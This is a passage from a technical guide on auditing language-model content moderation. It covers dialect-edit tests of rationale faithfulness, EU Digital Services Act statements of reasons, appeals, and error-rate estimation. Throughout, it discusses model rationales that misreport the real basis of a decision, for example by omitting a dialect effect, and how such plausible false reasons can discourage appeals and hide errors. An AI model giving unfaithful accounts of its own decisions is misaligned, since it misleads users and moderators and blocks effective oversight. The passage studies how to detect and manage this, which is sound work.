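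**Sample size.** Let s be the share of pairs whose decision changes in either direction and d the smallest net effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% level, the operator needs about

n = 7.84 × s / d²

If 10% of decisions change, detecting a net effect of 5 percentage points takes about 310 pairs, and detecting one of 2 points takes about 1,960. More random changes raise the share of decisions that change, s, and therefore the number of pairs needed. An influence is easiest to detect in posts near a rule's boundary, but measuring how often it affects ordinary traffic requires a random sample.

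Two people, at least one of whom knows the dialect well, should check the edits by comparing each pair without seeing the model's decisions. They should reject a pair if the edit changes the meaning, makes the insult stronger or sounds unnatural, or if they would decide the two versions differently under the policy. This step removes many pairs. An automated check by Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed features because their edits had also changed something else.

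The model should judge each version of a post at least five times, including a control version with an unrelated edit. For 400 posts, this takes 400 × 3 × 5 = 6,000 runs. The operator calculates the share of runs that end in removal for each version and compares these shares within each post. Runs on the same post are not independent, so McNemar's test on all the runs together would overstate the evidence. A paired t-test on the per-post differences avoids this. Törnberg used such a test to compare the two dialects, after averaging each text's labels over repeated runs.

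When editing a feature reliably changes the decision, readers mark whether either rationale in the pair gives that feature as a reason. A language model can help with the marking if people check a sample. The model that Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and it tended to find mentions that people didn't.

A report of this test should give the model and policy versions, the number of pairs tested and rejected, the number of changes in each direction, the rate of change under the control edit, and the mention rate with its denominator. In the earlier example of 400 pairs, the net effect is 6 points (95% interval 2.4 to 9.6), and the rationales cite dialect in 2 of the 56 changed pairs. The operator should list every feature it tested, including those with no significant effect, because a clean result applies only to those features and only to effects large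 enough for the sample to detect.

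## Using the records in human review, user notices and appeals

When the invented forum removes a post, its software can turn the model's record into a notice for the member. A moderator may read the same record during a review or an appeal. A false rationale, such as one that leaves out the effect of dialect on the decision, can therefore mislead both the member and the moderator.

### What a statement of reasons must contain

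The EU's Digital Services Act, which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons for restricting their content (Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU). The duty covers removals, demotions, withheld payments and suspended accounts, whether the service considers the content illegal or in breach of its own terms. It doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, or when the service has no electronic contact details for the user.

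A model's record can supply only part of the statement.

| Required information | From the record | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Decision | Territory, duration |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Quoted passage, rationale | Whether someone reported the post |
| Any use of automation in finding the post or deciding | Nothing | The service's logs |
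| The law or rule relied on, and why the content breaks it | Rule citation, rationale | Text of the rule |
| How to contest the decision | Nothing | Standard text |

The forum's software should fill in the automation field, because a moderator may confirm the decision after the model has produced its output. A complete notice might read: "We removed your post under R2, which forbids insults aimed at a person, because you called another member a worthless idiot. Software found the post and removed it without human review. You can complain here within six months, go to a dispute settlement body or go to court."

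Article 17 has no exemption for small companies, but the Act exempts most micro and small enterprises from having to run an internal complaint system and send their statements to a public database.

### The Transparency Database

The European Commission runs that database, and its *API and Schema* describes fields similar to those of a moderation record. Platforms choose the restriction, the type of content and one of 16 categories from closed lists. They also state whether the content was illegal or against their terms. In free text, they describe the facts (up to 5,000 characters), name the rule (up to 500) and explain why the content breaks it (up to 2,000). Separate fields cover automated detection and automated decisions. The sample statement has no field for severity, confidence, or the version of the policy or model.

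The categories overlap, so platforms can apply them inconsistently. An insult on the forum could fit "cyber violence", "illegal or harmful speech" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Two platforms with the same rule could choose different categories, and a count by category would then suggest that they moderate differently even if only their labels differed.

The database also can't ensure that the free text is informative. In the documentation's sample, the facts field contains only the words "facts about the decision", and the sample reply shows that the statement was created. This is placeholder text, but the schema of a model's record can't ensure informative text either.

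Early audits found problems in the entries platforms submitted to the EU's DSA Transparency Database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that the platforms only partly followed the intended structure and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. *Automated Transparency* (2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed. Both audits cover the database's first months, so current entries may be better or worse.

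The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes continuing checks on data quality and consistency, some of which may change the database's contents. Anyone studying vague explanations has to download the full archive. According to the Commission's download page, the light version omits the explanations and the description of the facts.

### Whether an unfaithful rationale meets the duty

Suppose the forum removes the version of the bike post written in African American Vernacular English but would have allowed it in standard English. The notice correctly cites R2 and explains that the post insults another member. Tests on edited posts have shown that dialect affects the model's decisions, but the notice doesn't mention dialect.

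Article 17 requires the service to explain why it considers the content incompatible with the rule, and the notice does that. The service must also state the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision". On a strict reading, the notice is incomplete if dialect influenced the outcome. On a narrower reading, the service takes the decision, not the model, and the service relied on the insult because its policy never mentions dialect. The narrower reading is more convincing if a moderator reviewed the post and removed it for the insult alone.

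The Act does not test whether a rationale is faithful to a model's internal process. Its clause on automation requires only information on the use of automated means. But Article 17 also requires statements precise enough, as far as reasonably possible, for users to contest the decision effectively. A member whose notice mentions only the insult can argue that it was friendly teasing. She has no reason to suspect that the forum treats her dialect differently, so she can't raise that stronger objection. Article 14 separately requires services to enforce their terms objectively and with regard to fundamental rights, so a dialect effect could be unlawful even if the notice disclosed it.

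Legal commentary offers comparisons but doesn't settle this case. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, treats the Act's moderation rules as rules of procedure. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* discusses the older duty of EU public bodies to give reasons, which exists so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them. If Article 17 has the same purpose, a false reason is a serious defect because it leads the user to challenge something other than the actual basis for the decision. But the forum is a private service, so the public bodies' duty doesn't bind it.

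A ruling under the EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Article 17 is worded differently, so the ruling supports the strict reading but doesn't settle the question.

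A correct citation with a sensible explanation probably meets most of the formal requirements as worded. An operator whose own tests show a dialect effect is in a weaker position, because it knows of a circumstance that its notices omit.

### Whether explanations make people more accurate

A human check helps only if the person can recognise a wrong record. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this on users who report illegal content, a task for which the Act requires a substantiated explanation. Their analysis covered 450 participants recruited in Germany, 150 in each of three groups. Everyone saw a feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, based on German cases about banned symbols, incitement, hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to choose the legal provision each illegal post broke and write their reasons.

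One group worked without help. Another saw a single highlighted provision with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both assisted groups, the help was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The table gives the share of participants who chose the correct provision.

| Help | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
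|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When participants saw a single suggestion and it was wrong, their accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points, compared with 8 points in the other group. Wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer were the most harmful, since participants rejected them less often than provisions that had nothing to do with the post. This matters for rule citation because models tend to confuse closely related rules.

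The small advantage of the single suggestion when it was right (4.7 points) may be due to chance. If both differences are taken at face value, the better design depends on how often the model is right. Let that share be a:

- one suggestion: 0.867a + 0.460(1 − a)
- arguments for and against: 0.820a + 0.740(1 − a)

People would be equally accurate with one suggestion or with the arguments if the model were right 86% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, people would be right 70% of the time with one suggestion and 79% with the arguments. GPT-5.2's rule citations on Reddit were right at most 61% of the time, so a forum with similar results should hesitate to highlight a single rule.

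The group that saw arguments also had no preselected answer, so part of the benefit might come from removing that answer rather than from the arguments. Many provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, and a fuller set could work differently. The accuracy tests compared the two kinds of help with each other, not with unaided reporting.

Neither kind of help reliably improved the reasons that participants wrote. The abstract suggests that a single suggestion can make the reasons worse, but none of the reported comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. The arguments also took longer to use. When the help was right, participants who saw arguments took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for the others. The arguments did not lead to milder action either. When the wrong provision was too broad, 91.7% of participants who saw arguments chose a severe measure, compared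 with 81.5% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

Participants in this study were users, and professional moderators may rely less on a suggestion. Research on other kinds of decisions raises similar concerns, though. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that interfaces that made people think before accepting a model's advice reduced over-reliance, but people liked those interfaces least. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations seldom help people outperform the model unless they make its answer easy to verify. In moderation, a quoted passage beside the full text of the rule is easier to check than a fluent paragraph.

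The forum's operator can measure how much the model's records influence its moderators by using past posts whose correct outcome is known. It shows moderators some posts with the right record and others with a record altered to cite a related rule. If moderators confirm 95% of the right records and 60% of the altered ones, they are mostly agreeing with whatever record they see. The operator can then have them choose a decision and a rule before they open the record, and repeat the test.

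### Why high ratings don't show faithfulness

Operators may want to ask moderators whether they like the rationales. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*. They had three models explain why English-language tweets had been censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia between 2011 and 2020, and experts rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For each country, the experts read 15 explanations from each model, and each explanation received two ratings.

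| Model | Fluency | Helpfulness | Accuracy at predicting censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 | 3.74 | 3.55 | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.57 | 3.64 | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.74 | 3.61 | 53.6% |

Llama 3.1 had the highest helpfulness score, although it was by far the worst at predicting which posts were censored. Large differences in predictive accuracy had almost no effect on the helpfulness scores, which are too close together to rank the models.

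The ratings also can't measure faithfulness because the models were explaining other people's decisions rather than their own. The prompt presented each post as censored and asked why. The models often had no access to the true reason either. One censored tweet reads "In Brazil even the dogs are good at football". The dataset records whether an author's whole profile was censored, which might explain a post like this, but a model that sees only the text has to invent a reason. Yadav and colleagues warn that the explanations may be unfaithful and merely match what people prefer.

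A high rating can still show that moderators understand a rationale and find it useful.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit began a wider test of model-based rule enforcement in August 2026. According to its announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which of their community's rules the system enforces automatically. For each rule, they decide whether a match goes to their review queue, is filtered or is removed. They can preview the results before switching a rule on, and afterwards they can review logs and statistics on how each rule performs.

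The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub uses language models to judge the intent of a post. Together with two other tools, it will eventually replace the enforcement functions of Automod, Reddit's older tool, which acts on fixed conditions such as keywords. Automod's other functions will remain. Reddit has tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities, according to Android Authority, and now offers it to newly created ones. The company doesn't yet consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

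Setting a separate action for each rule makes sense because GPT-5.2's accuracy on PluRule varied widely between kinds of rule. Rules Hub may use a different model with different results, but moderators could reasonably start by sending every rule's matches to the review queue, then allow automatic removal only for rules whose matches they nearly always confirm.

The preview runs a rule on older posts and shows which ones the system would flag. To estimate the system's precision and recall, moderators still have to judge the flagged posts and a sample of the ones it passed. A community with few past violations will learn little from previewing the rules that are broken least often.

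The logs are meant to let moderators see why the system acted. That makes errors easier to investigate, but a logged reason needs the same tests as any other rationale.

### What to store for an appeal

Under Article 20 of the Act, all platforms except most small ones must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after notice of a decision. People who reported a post can also complain if it stays up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the decision was unfounded. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform can't decide them solely by automated means.

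To reconstruct a decision months later, the operator should store:

- the post and any context that the model received, such as the comment above it
- the version of the policy, with its exceptions
- the version of the model, the prompt and the settings
- the full record as the model returned it, including any reasoning trace and any score used for routing
- the notice that the member received
- each reviewer's decision, cited rule and reason for changing the record

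The policy version matters because rules change. If the forum removes a post in March and narrows exception E1 in May, a moderator reviewing the removal in June has to apply the March wording, under which the exception may have covered the whole post.

Rerunning the model can't replace the original record of a decision. A newer version may allow the post or remove it for a different reason, and even the same version may write a different rationale. The new output may help a moderator reconsider the post, but it isn't evidence of why the forum originally removed it.

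Six months is too short a retention period for disputed cases. A member can take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and up to 180 in highly complex cases. If the member complains on the last possible day and then goes to that body, the forum may still need the record a year after the removal. The stored files will contain personal data, so the forum should restrict access and set a deletion date. It should also remove names from quoted passages before sending a statement to the Transparency Database, which doesn't accept personal data.

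### What overturned decisions reveal

The stored records let the operator count successful appeals by cited rule. In this invented example, the forum has made 10,000 removals.

| Cited rule | Removals | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (threats) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2.0% |
| R2 (insults) | 4,000 | 400 | 160 | 40% | 4.0% |
| R3 (advertising) | 5,000 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0.5% |

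Most of the overturned removals cited R2, so the operator should read those 160 first. If 120 of them quote abuse to report it, the model is failing to apply E1, which an overall reversal rate would not show. The operator can then rewrite the exception or add examples of it.

Some appeals reveal a wrong citation without changing the outcome. A moderator may find that a post removed under R2 contained a threat, not an insult. The removal stands under R1, so the error doesn't appear in a count of reversals. The operator should record "upheld under another rule" as a separate result and send the member a corrected notice.

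The figures for R3 are harder to interpret. Half of the appeals succeeded, but only 1% of members appealed. Perhaps nearly all the other removals were correct, or perhaps most advertisers posted again elsewhere. Appealed cases are a biased sample because whether members appeal depends on how sure they are of their case, how much the post matters to them and what they learned from the notice.

A short calculation shows how strong this bias can be. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, w the share of wrongly removed members who appeal, and c the share of correctly removed members who appeal. If reviewers always decide correctly, then

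share of appeals that succeed = ew / (ew + (1 − e)c)

If 5% of removals are wrong (e), and 20% of wrongly removed members (w) and 2% of correctly removed members (c) appeal, 34% of appeals succeed. Suppose the forum then starts sending more persuasive rationales, and only 5% of wrongly removed members appeal. The success rate falls to 12%, although the model makes as many errors as before. Plausible but false rationales can therefore conceal errors by discouraging the appeals that would reveal them.

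To correct for this, the operator can have moderators review a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. Suppose they check 300 of the 3,600 such removals under R2 and find 12 wrong, or 4%. That implies about 144 errors among the 3,600, which brings the total to 304 when added to the 160 found on appeal. The estimated error rate for R2 is then 7.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 10%, compared with 4.0% from appeals alone. The moderators should judge these posts without seeing the model's rationale.

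Finding posts that the model wrongly allowed requires a separate random sample. Someone who reported such a post may complain, but a post that nobody reported never reaches an appeal. Article 15 requires services above the small-enterprise threshold to publish both the number of reversed decisions and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Services can count reversals from the appeal records, but they have to estimate the error rate from the random samples.
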